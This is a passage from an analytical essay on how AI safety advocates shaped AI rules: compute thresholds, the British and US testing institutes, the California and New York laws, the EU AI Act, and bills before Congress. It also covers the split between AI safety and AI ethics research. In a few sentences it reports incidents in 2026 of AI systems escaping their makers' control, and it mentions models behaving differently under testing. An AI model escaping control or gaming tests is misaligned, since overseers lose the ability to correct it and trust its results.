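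Research on regulatory capture in AI finds more pressure for weak rules than for strict ones. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). The experts mainly worried that capture would leave the country with no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. Of these concerns, the last applies to AI safety, since many AI ethics researchers think talk of extinction has crowded out discussion of discrimination and labour. When asked how industry exerts influence, 15 of the 17 mentioned setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy and 10 mentioned steering academic research.

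*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 ways in which companies and governments undermine regulation and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The arguments that most often accompanied these instances were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires leaving companies alone. All three oppose regulation, so the findings give little support to the idea that companies mainly get their way by exaggerating the danger of their products. The researchers are critics of the industry and did not try to measure how much capture occurs, so the figures are best read as a guide to which arguments reporters encounter.

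Officials and companies can also use the charge of capture to get rid of rules they dislike. The LessWrong post *reverse regulatory capture* recommends equal scepticism towards companies that ask for regulation and companies that oppose it, since both have money at stake. That seems right, so Anthropic's support for a law should not count for or against it until somebody has worked out who would pay.

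### Too close to stop them

On the day of the flotation, the online magazine AI Frontiers published the opposite criticism. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI, and that humanists should take the lead. The Center for AI Safety, which publishes the magazine, has received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has made a related charge in the magazine against utilitarians at AI companies. He has also advised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and a competitor of Anthropic. The critics' own ties are a reason to check their facts, but they don't refute the argument.

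Williams can point to several of the ties described above. A funder's senior staff have gone to work for a company that the funder's main donors helped to start, and that company's shares may soon pay for much of the field. People in that position can find reasons why a ban would be premature without being corrupt. But some of the harshest attacks on Anthropic now come from inside the AI safety community. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the flotation to demand a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction. One speaker, Jacob Coxon, had resigned as a researcher at Anthropic two months earlier. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

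Williams and those who allege regulatory capture disagree about what safety campaigners want, but both would expect modest laws that the leading companies can accept. California's 2025 law fits that description. However, it could also be modest simply because legislators passed what they had the votes for, so its modesty cannot show which side is right.

### The case for working inside

Open Philanthropy argued in 2017 that if a few companies are going to build transformative AI, people who care about safety should be where the decisions are made. There they could study the most advanced models directly, make safety research a respectable career, and influence what the companies tell governments. Anthropic adds that a careful company can start a "race to the top", in which competitors have to match its safety standards to keep customers and staff.

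Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, is more troubled. He sees a double-digit percentage chance that this technology will destroy humanity's future, and he does not think Anthropic is immune to the pressures of the race. He took the job anyway because he thought he could do useful work there on Claude's behavior. This reasoning is sound if the company would exist without him and if his work makes its models safer than a replacement's would. Outsiders can hardly verify either condition, and his salary gives him an incentive to believe both.

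What happened at OpenAI is discouraging. In 2023 the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Less than a year later Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike joined Anthropic. OpenAI lost a respected researcher and suffered some embarrassment, but it still released its next product.

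Anthropic has at times kept to its principles when doing so harmed the company. Early in 2026 it refused to let the US armed forces use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary responded with sanctions under two supply-chain laws, which *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* counts among the company's setbacks. The refusal is better evidence that conscientious insiders have influence than published principles are. But it concerned what customers may do with a model, and slowing the development of the next one would be a much larger sacrifice.

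By Mowshowitz's reading of its share prospectus, Anthropic has told investors that it plans to use AI to speed up its own AI research and expects to lose to its competitors if it fails to do so. It will let in outside evaluators voluntarily, but it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. An employee who wants Anthropic to slow down therefore needs a law or an agreement that also binds its competitors.

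## How the network's proposals became rules, or failed to

No American or European law requires AI companies to slow down. The rules now in force require developers of advanced AI to test their models, publish safety plans or report accidents. AI safety researchers had published most of these ideas before legislators took them up, but that is weak evidence of influence, since officials may have thought of them independently or heard them elsewhere. A law's wording and the names of its drafters are better evidence, and often show whether the network originated a proposal, helped draft the legal text, was one of several allies, or played no part.

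### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold makes a law apply to any model whose training used more than a set number of arithmetical operations. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. For most language models, it is about six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) multiplied by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

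6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

This is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, but less than half the 10²⁶ in President Biden's executive order of October 2023.

GovAI says it produced some of the earliest work on governing AI through computing power and was sending comments on AI policy to American agencies by 2022. But the two papers it cites for the first claim came out in 2024, after the October 2023 executive order. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper that GovAI staff helped write, is better evidence of its influence on the order. The paper gave 10²⁶ operations as an example of where a threshold might lie, and the order used the same number.

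Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry. Companies had to tell the government whether they planned to train a model above the threshold, how they would protect it from theft, and how it had performed in safety tests. Models trained mainly on biological data had a much lower threshold, 10²³. Companies did not need permission to train or release a model.

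RAND's part in the order is known mainly from a December 2023 Politico report that RAND had helped write it, including its reporting requirements. Politico cited a RAND researcher and a recording of an internal meeting. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* described the whole order as "heavily shaped" by RAND and noted that RAND had taken $25 million from Open Philanthropy. That description overstates RAND's role, because much of the order's more than 100 pages dealt with discrimination, workers, privacy and immigration, which were not RAND's concerns. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser from CSET, also had more authority over AI policy than any think tank. The network helped originate the reporting rule and, if Politico's account is right, helped draft it.

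President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. By then, nobody outside the companies knew of a released model that had crossed the threshold. State laws in California and New York use the same number, 10²⁶.

In December 2023, European negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model above this threshold poses "systemic risk", although its developer can contest this. The European Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. Researchers in the network had promoted the use of compute thresholds, but their part in choosing this figure is less clear.

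The main objection to compute thresholds is that the amount of training computation is a rough guide to a model's danger. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of training, and a model can perform better if it spends longer on each answer. Under Trump's June 2026 order on advanced AI, the government will instead use classified tests of a model's hacking ability to decide whether the order covers it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

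### Government testing in Britain and the United States

In 2021 Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments themselves learn to measure and monitor AI systems. Britain was the first country to do this on a large scale. Its government announced a £100 million taskforce on AI models in April 2023 and chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead it. Hogarth had just published an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI".

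Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that May. A few days later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. When Sunak announced a global summit in June, policymakers were "in a state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023). The network's warnings clearly contributed to this, but so did ChatGPT and the company executives who signed the statement. The same month, the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank with no particular tie to effective altruism, also proposed a national laboratory to test advanced AI.

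Critics of the taskforce focused on the people it consulted. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) described Paul Christiano, one of its advisers, as an "EA evangelist". The government did not answer when the newspaper asked whether he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, his former employer. He also ran the Alignment Research Center, one of the taskforce's technical partners, which Holden Karnofsky advised. These ties of employment and advice are real, but the advisory board also included the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and two other national security officials, who had their own reasons for wanting to know what the models could do.

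At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Several leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release, and Britain turned its taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. The testing agreement was voluntary, and in April 2024 Politico reported that most of the companies had not given the institute access to an unreleased model. The institute tested some unreleased models later that year, including one each from Anthropic and OpenAI.

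The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Henry de Zoete, one of its two current directors, advised Sunak on AI before the summit. He co-wrote the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). No British law yet requires companies to submit models for testing. In October 2026 ministers were still struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

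Sunak later became a paid senior adviser to Anthropic, an appointment that the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments reviewed under the rules for former ministers (*Business Appointment Application*, 2025). He took the post well after leaving office, so it is weak evidence of why he held the summit. In Britain the network came up with the idea of testing and supplied some of the people who did it, while elected politicians decided to pay for it.

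The United States announced its own institute at the time of the Bletchley summit and hired Christiano as its head of AI safety in 2024. It has fared much worse than the British one. It has been renamed twice under Trump and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). One director started in April 2026 and lost the job within days, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its findings, and the White House has informally asked its staff to report to one of its own offices. Some critics fear this reporting arrangement will politicise the results, while others think it could bring the centre more money and attention.

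Trump's order of June 2026 nevertheless asks companies to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before they give the models to "trusted partners", such as firms that run power grids. Participation is voluntary, and the order's opening section rejects "overly burdensome regulation" (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, White House). The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends giving part of this work to federally funded research centres, so that somebody outside the agencies can catch mistakes. The White House finished its testing framework in August but did not publish it, so outsiders know little about the details (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains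 hidden*, 2026).

In September 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, six companies signed another voluntary accord with the White House. They have since agreed to appoint an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By the end of January they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

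AI safety researchers had proposed outside audits years earlier, but there is little sign that they brought about this accord. Trump officials were publicly attacking effective altruism in the same month. The incidents probably did more than the researchers to persuade the White House.

### Safety plans and incident reports

AI companies' written safety plans were voluntary at first. In September 2023 the evaluation group at the Alignment Research Center, now METR, promoted what it called responsible scaling policies, in which a company states in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for and what precautions it will take if a model has them. Anthropic published the first that month, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own versions.

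In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced California's SB 1047. In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill, which means they help write it and campaign for it. SB 1047's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group better known for its work on incomes and corporate power. Encode had begun by opposing the use of algorithms in bail decisions, an AI ethics cause. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Elon Musk also supported the bill. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had co-founded a company that sold AI safety tools, and he gave up his shares after critics suggested that the company could profit from the bill.

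Wiener weakened the bill repeatedly to win votes. He dropped a proposed state regulator and criminal penalties for lying about compliance, and he limited the attorney general's power to sue a company before its model had done harm. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous.

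Newsom then sought advice from a group of academics whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. The group's June 2025 report recommended transparency, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, to follow the report, and Newsom signed the bill that September. Encode and the economic group's sister organisation were sponsors again. The third sponsor was the Secure AI Project, whose co-founder Nick Beckstead had run the FTX Future Fund.

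In New York, assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes wrote a similar bill, the RAISE Act. The version the legislature first passed prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to California's law.

| | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
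|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | models trained with over 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | developers of models over 10²⁶ operations with revenue above $500 million | much the same developers as SB 53 |
| Safety plan | write it, follow it and be able to shut the model down | publish it and follow it | publish it and follow it |
| Yearly outside audit | yes | no | no |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
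| Largest fine | a share of the model's training cost | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Status | vetoed | in force since January 2026 | takes effect in January 2027 |

California's law kept the earlier bill's safety plans and incident reports but dropped the audits, the shutdown requirement and the largest fines. The network helped draft both bills, and it had enough influence to get the stronger one through the legislature but not to get Governor Newsom to sign it. He accepted a milder version after a committee that included an opponent had endorsed it. In New York, the evidence supports calling the network an ally, since Bores and Gounardes led the work on the bill and groups such as Encode campaigned for it.

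A June 2026 House bill would similarly require developers to report dangerous capabilities in their models, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

### The European rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated AI according to its use. It set strict rules for software that sorted job applications and hardly any for spam filters. The draft had no rules for general-purpose models, which can do both tasks. The Future of Life Institute objected to this in its response that summer. It argued that if the law regulated only uses, a small firm that built a recruitment tool on someone else's model would carry the whole burden, although only the model's developer could fix many of its faults.

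The institute kept pressing the point when few other organisations paid attention to it. In November 2021 the Slovenian government, then chairing talks among the member states, proposed to leave general-purpose systems largely outside the law. The institute lobbied against this and ran a website and newsletter on the Act that people on all sides used. France took over the chair in 2022 and proposed to bring such systems back in, months before ChatGPT was released.

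ChatGPT then made the gap obvious. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute published a statement urging the EU to cover general-purpose AI. More than 50 people and organisations signed it, including Timnit Gebru. The European Parliament added duties for such models that June. Gebru and the Future of Life Institute disagreed on most other issues, so the rules can't be credited to one movement.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the duties with codes of conduct, partly to protect European developers such as the French company Mistral. Under the final agreement, reached that December, all developers of general-purpose models must supply technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open models. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious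 incidents.

The network had more influence over the details. The Act left much of the detail of its requirements to a code of practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission in 2024 and 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now works on AI safety, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Markus Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair of the group on companies' internal governance, under the former Dutch MEP Marietje Schaake. The code requires companies to write safety frameworks much like the ones METR had promoted, and usually to let outside evaluators test their models. Hundreds of companies, academics and campaigners commented on the drafts.

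The duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce them under the Act, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Future of Life Institute was an early advocate of the rules in the Act and later one of several allies supporting them. People from the network were among the drafters of the code's safety part.

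### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute made the most famous of the failed proposals. In an open letter in March 2023, it asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio and Musk. Musk founded a new AI company that same month. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little.

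No leading laboratory paused and no government imposed a moratorium, but the letter had some effect on the debate. In April a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act wrote that they shared some of its concerns, though not its more alarmist statements, and called for a world summit on AI. The letter also contained a longer, less noticed list of requests, including new regulators, tracking of large amounts of computing power, auditing and public money for safety research. Governments have since provided some of each. Others were asking for the same things, so the letter deserves only part of the credit.

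### Licensing

Licensing would require developers to get government permission before training or releasing an advanced model. *Frontier AI Regulation* discussed the idea in 2023, and Sam Altman and Microsoft supported it that spring. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, included it in a plan for AI legislation. Start-ups, investors and civil liberties groups objected, and licensing went no further for three years.

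The network's clearest attempt at drafting a licensing law was a model bill published in 2024 by the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group founded to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. The bill found little support in Congress and did not advance. Licensing came up again in late 2026, after several AI systems had escaped their developers' control. By then the government was sometimes acting as though it already had the power to license AI. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Trump administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, even though the administration's June order stopped short of licensing.

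### The bills before Congress

Congress had passed no general law on advanced AI by early December 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). That month, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing their leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Congress had no consensus, and Trump opposed regulation (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

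*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that each set out a full system of AI oversight. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The table also includes the proposed ban on superintelligence.

| Bill | Main backers | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan, Democrat | private, independent bodies check models; no binding federal safety standards |
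| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, Democrat | private, independent bodies check models; developers need approval before each release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican | government evaluators work inside companies; binding standards; developers are liable for some unintended actions of their models |
| Superintelligence ban | Bernie Sanders, independent, and Greg Casar, Democrat | permanent ban, with a pause on the most advanced AI until a new department writes safety rules |

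The FRONTIER Act changed substantially within a few months. In July Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had called licences the wrong path, introduced it with Trahan and others. It aimed to prevent a patchwork of state rules by setting uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Trahan's revised version would keep stronger state laws in force, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

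The SAFE AI Act is closest to what many AI safety researchers want. It would let the regulator limit how fast a company increases its models' abilities and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. Together, these powers could stop a company from handing its research over entirely to AI. Hashim and colleagues rate it the strongest of the three, but note that most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed.

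It is hard to tell how much of this text came from the network. The idea of private inspectors working under government licence goes back at least to 2019, when the law professor Gillian Hadfield proposed it with Jack Clark, then at OpenAI. But people involved in writing some of the current bills have discussed conditions that could exclude the network's evaluators. The LessWrong user ethanelasky, who urged AI safety researchers to talk to congressional staff, describes three. Inspectors might have to be for-profit companies, wait before hiring former employees of AI companies, or refuse money from funders with ties to those companies. The last condition could rule out any group that Coefficient Giving supports, because Dustin Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic. These discussions suggest that the network does not control the drafting, but the account rests on private conversations, and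 the conditions may never appear in a bill.

The proposed ban on superintelligence can be traced more clearly to the network. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has published a draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, and in October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a public statement calling for a prohibition. Sanders and Casar's bill, introduced in September 2026, defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill as individuals, but considers it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

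Sanders and Casar are leading progressives, and Sanders also has his own reasons to confront large technology companies. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) presents the bill as progressives drawing a line amid calls from industry and government for a pause. The network first proposed a ban, but there is no good public evidence that it drafted the bill.

All these bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their backers will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, which should make hearings and votes easier to get, but Trump can still veto whatever passes.

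| Proposal | The network's part | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US reporting rule at 10²⁶ operations | originator and reported drafter | revoked; the number survives in state law |
| EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations | an originator of the approach; part in choosing the number unclear | in force |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | originator, and supplied some staff and advisers | operating; companies take part voluntarily |
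| US testing order and accord of 2026 | originator of the idea, bystander to the decision | voluntary |
| SB 1047 | drafter | vetoed |
| SB 53 | drafter, with allies | in force |
| RAISE Act | one ally among several | takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | early advocate, then one ally among several; a drafter of the code | in force |
| Six-month pause | originator | failed |
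| Licensing | an early advocate, alongside companies | no law; proposed in the MONITOR Act |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | source of some ideas; part in drafting unclear | not passed |
| Ban on superintelligence | originator of the idea; part in drafting unclear | not passed |

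## Why AI safety and AI ethics researchers disagree about risk and regulation

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to a handful of companies that build the most advanced AI models. Many AI ethics researchers worry more about the employers, landlords and police forces that already use much simpler systems. They and AI safety researchers both want governments to regulate AI, but they disagree about which harms governments should address first and whether warnings of extinction make the other harms harder to address.

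### What each group fears

Suppose an employer uses a large language model to sort job applications. An AI ethics researcher would ask whether the model rejects Black or older applicants more often than others with the same qualifications, whether a rejected applicant can appeal, and who is liable for any discrimination. An AI safety researcher would be more interested in whether the underlying model could help someone write malware or design a pathogen, whether it behaves differently when it detects a test, and whether a thief could copy it.

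| | AI safety | AI ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | loss of human control over advanced AI; its use for biological weapons or cyberattacks | discrimination, surveillance, misinformation and exploited labour |
| Whom to regulate | developers of the most capable models | anyone who builds or uses a system that affects people's lives |
| Favoured rules | tests before release, compute thresholds, security against theft | liability for harm, independent audits, civil rights law, labour protection |

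A rule that covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would miss a small program that a bank uses to refuse loans, and discrimination law offers little protection against the theft of a model that nobody has used yet. A legislature can adopt both kinds of rule, as the European Union did in its AI Act.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares a manifesto from each side with one by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects a misaligned superintelligence to disempower or kill everyone, and wants governments to jointly halt or strictly control AI development. DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, wants marginalised communities to help decide what gets built and to refuse harmful systems even when they are feasible. So MIRI and DAIR both think people can and sometimes should decline to build a technology,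 while Andreessen believes more technology can solve any material problem. One text per side cannot show what most researchers think, and few people in AI safety are as pessimistic as MIRI.

The two fields' research overlaps more than the manifestos suggest. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 AI safety papers, mostly from laboratories and individual researchers. One of the two researchers read the titles and abstracts and recorded each paper's risks and remedies. Ethics papers dealt most often with discrimination, and safety papers with badly specified or tested systems. But both fields studied misleading benchmarks, malicious use, gaps in governance and the difficulty of explaining what a model is doing. Ethics researchers typically wanted explanations so that somebody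 could be held accountable when a system failed, while safety researchers wanted them to help prevent failures.

The two groups also agree on some policies. Both want outsiders to be able to examine companies' models, and Gebru and the Future of Life Institute each urged the EU to regulate general-purpose AI.

### How often they write papers together

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues left open whether AI safety was a more closed field than AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers with whom in both fields. They found that 83.1% of ties between co-authors joined two people from the same field, a pattern called homophily.

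For example, a network of ten co-author ties might have five between safety researchers, three between ethics researchers, and two between the fields. Eight of the ten ties stay within a field, so overall homophily is 80%. Seven ties involve a safety researcher, and five of those (71%) stay within safety. Five ties involve an ethics researcher, and three of those (60%) stay within ethics. Both figures are below 80% because each field's total includes both cross-field ties but only its own internal ties. Roytburg and Miller's figures have the same pattern, with 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. If people in two equally large and active fields chose co-authors at random, overall homophily would be about 50%.

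The study began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI safety and ethics, published between 2020 and 2025. Roytburg and Miller drew up 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "labor rights". They kept papers that matched at least one keyword, then had a language model discard those whose main subject was neither safety nor ethics. This left 6,442 papers. Each paper received a score:

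safety keywords matched ÷ all keywords matched

Roytburg and Miller scored 2,874 papers as pure safety (a score of 1), 2,959 as pure ethics (a score of 0) and 609 as mixed. They scored each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers in the sample, and built the network from the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers there.

More than half of those authors, 2,328, had mixed scores. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that over four-fifths of collaborations join people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. A paper by a pure safety author and a pure ethics author would have to match only safety keywords and only ethics keywords, which is impossible, so the ties between the fields must involve people with mixed scores. The three percentages are exactly consistent with each other if the calculation put each author it counted into one of two groups, presumably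 the one closer to the author's score.

The scoring also makes co-authors look alike, since any two of them share at least one paper and its keywords. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels among authors, but this does not remove the effect. Some of the 83.1% therefore comes from the method, though nobody has worked out how much.

Their other main finding is that a few people provide most of the links between the two fields. The abstract says that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the bridging connections, but the figures in the results are for authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 86.4%, so most of this concentration is unrelated to the divide. A few prolific authors would connect almost any two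 groups in this network.

A better sign of separation is that chains of up to five co-authorships connect only 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. But such chains connect ethics researchers to one another even less often, in 15.0% of pairs.

The keywords may have distorted the results further. In a trial on 225 papers, they had a false-positive rate of 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics, so Roytburg and Miller added the language model to remove irrelevant papers. The keywords still determined whether a paper was classed as safety or ethics. "AI governance" was an ethics keyword, so a paper on compute thresholds could count as ethics.

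In *Whose Safety?*, published in November 2026, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro reclassified many of the same papers using a narrower definition of AI safety, limited to the misuse, misalignment and loss of control of highly capable systems. Only 27.3% of the papers they matched from Roytburg and Miller's safety group met this definition. Most of the others were about making ordinary models reliable or about machine learning in general. The homophily figure is therefore weak evidence of how often people who fear extinction work with people who study discrimination.

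Leaving out preprints, which researchers post before peer review, could bias the result in either direction. Many AI safety researchers publish mainly in preprints and on forums, so the sample misses some of the people most likely to work only with one another. But it also misses large joint reports, such as the 2025 International AI Safety Report. Contributors to that report included many researchers who worry about losing control of AI, as well as the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who co-wrote a 2023 essay called "AI safety on whose terms?"

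Even with perfect labels, a gap in co-authorship would be unsurprising, because people mostly write papers with others who study the same subject. Roytburg and Miller did not measure any other pair of neighbouring fields, so it is unclear whether this gap is unusually wide.

### The distraction argument

Many AI ethics researchers think warnings about extinction do harm by drawing limited press and legislative attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Companies may welcome a focus on future disasters because it requires them to change little about their current products. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes a 2023 Nature editorial that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

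Some AI safety advocates have made the charge easier to believe. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that once we are all extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter".

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the argument through three experiments with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. They registered their hypotheses in advance. One group read five news headlines and opening lines about existential risks from AI, another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential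 headlines changed average ratings compared with the control group.

| Rating | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | −0.42* | +0.11* |

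*Not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only one rating fell in the May experiment, by an amount that narrowly missed statistical significance, and it did not fall again in the larger June experiment. Participants in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm. This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people care less about discrimination or job losses, at least in the first few minutes afterwards.

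But a participant can rate one danger highly without lowering their rating of another, whereas a senator who spends an afternoon on one bill has less time for others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Evidence about institutions is more limited. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda and colleagues examined each premise of the distraction argument and found the argument largely unsupported. They noted that California's governor had signed several bills on present harms such as deepfakes, and that President Biden's 2023 order also covered such harms. Co-author Risto Uuk worked for the Future of Life Institute. Their examples show that governments kept addressing present harms, but they might have done more if extinction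 had not been on the agenda.

By Silva and Oduro's count, AI safety papers at ten conferences rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, overtaking AI ethics papers, which rose from 318 to 1,213. Ethics papers kept pace with the growth of the conferences, remaining between 5% and 7% of all accepted papers.

Britain's decision to exclude bias from the work of its AI Security Institute is a stronger example for critics. But ministers made it as they shifted their focus to crime and national security, so it is not clear that fear of extinction was the cause.

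Campaigners against catastrophic risk now have a practical reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about harms such as job losses and damage to mental health raised concern about AI more than messages about extinction did. Several of the researchers work for advocacy groups that want the public to demand regulation.

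### The charge of speculation

Critics of AI safety have also long objected that the main danger it addresses is imaginary. In 2023 the Washington Post called extinction from AI "a purely hypothetical risk". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, 42% of whom agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Only 27% thought existing machine learning methods could produce it. One respondent wrote that language models lacked the reasoning abilities to create new knowledge.

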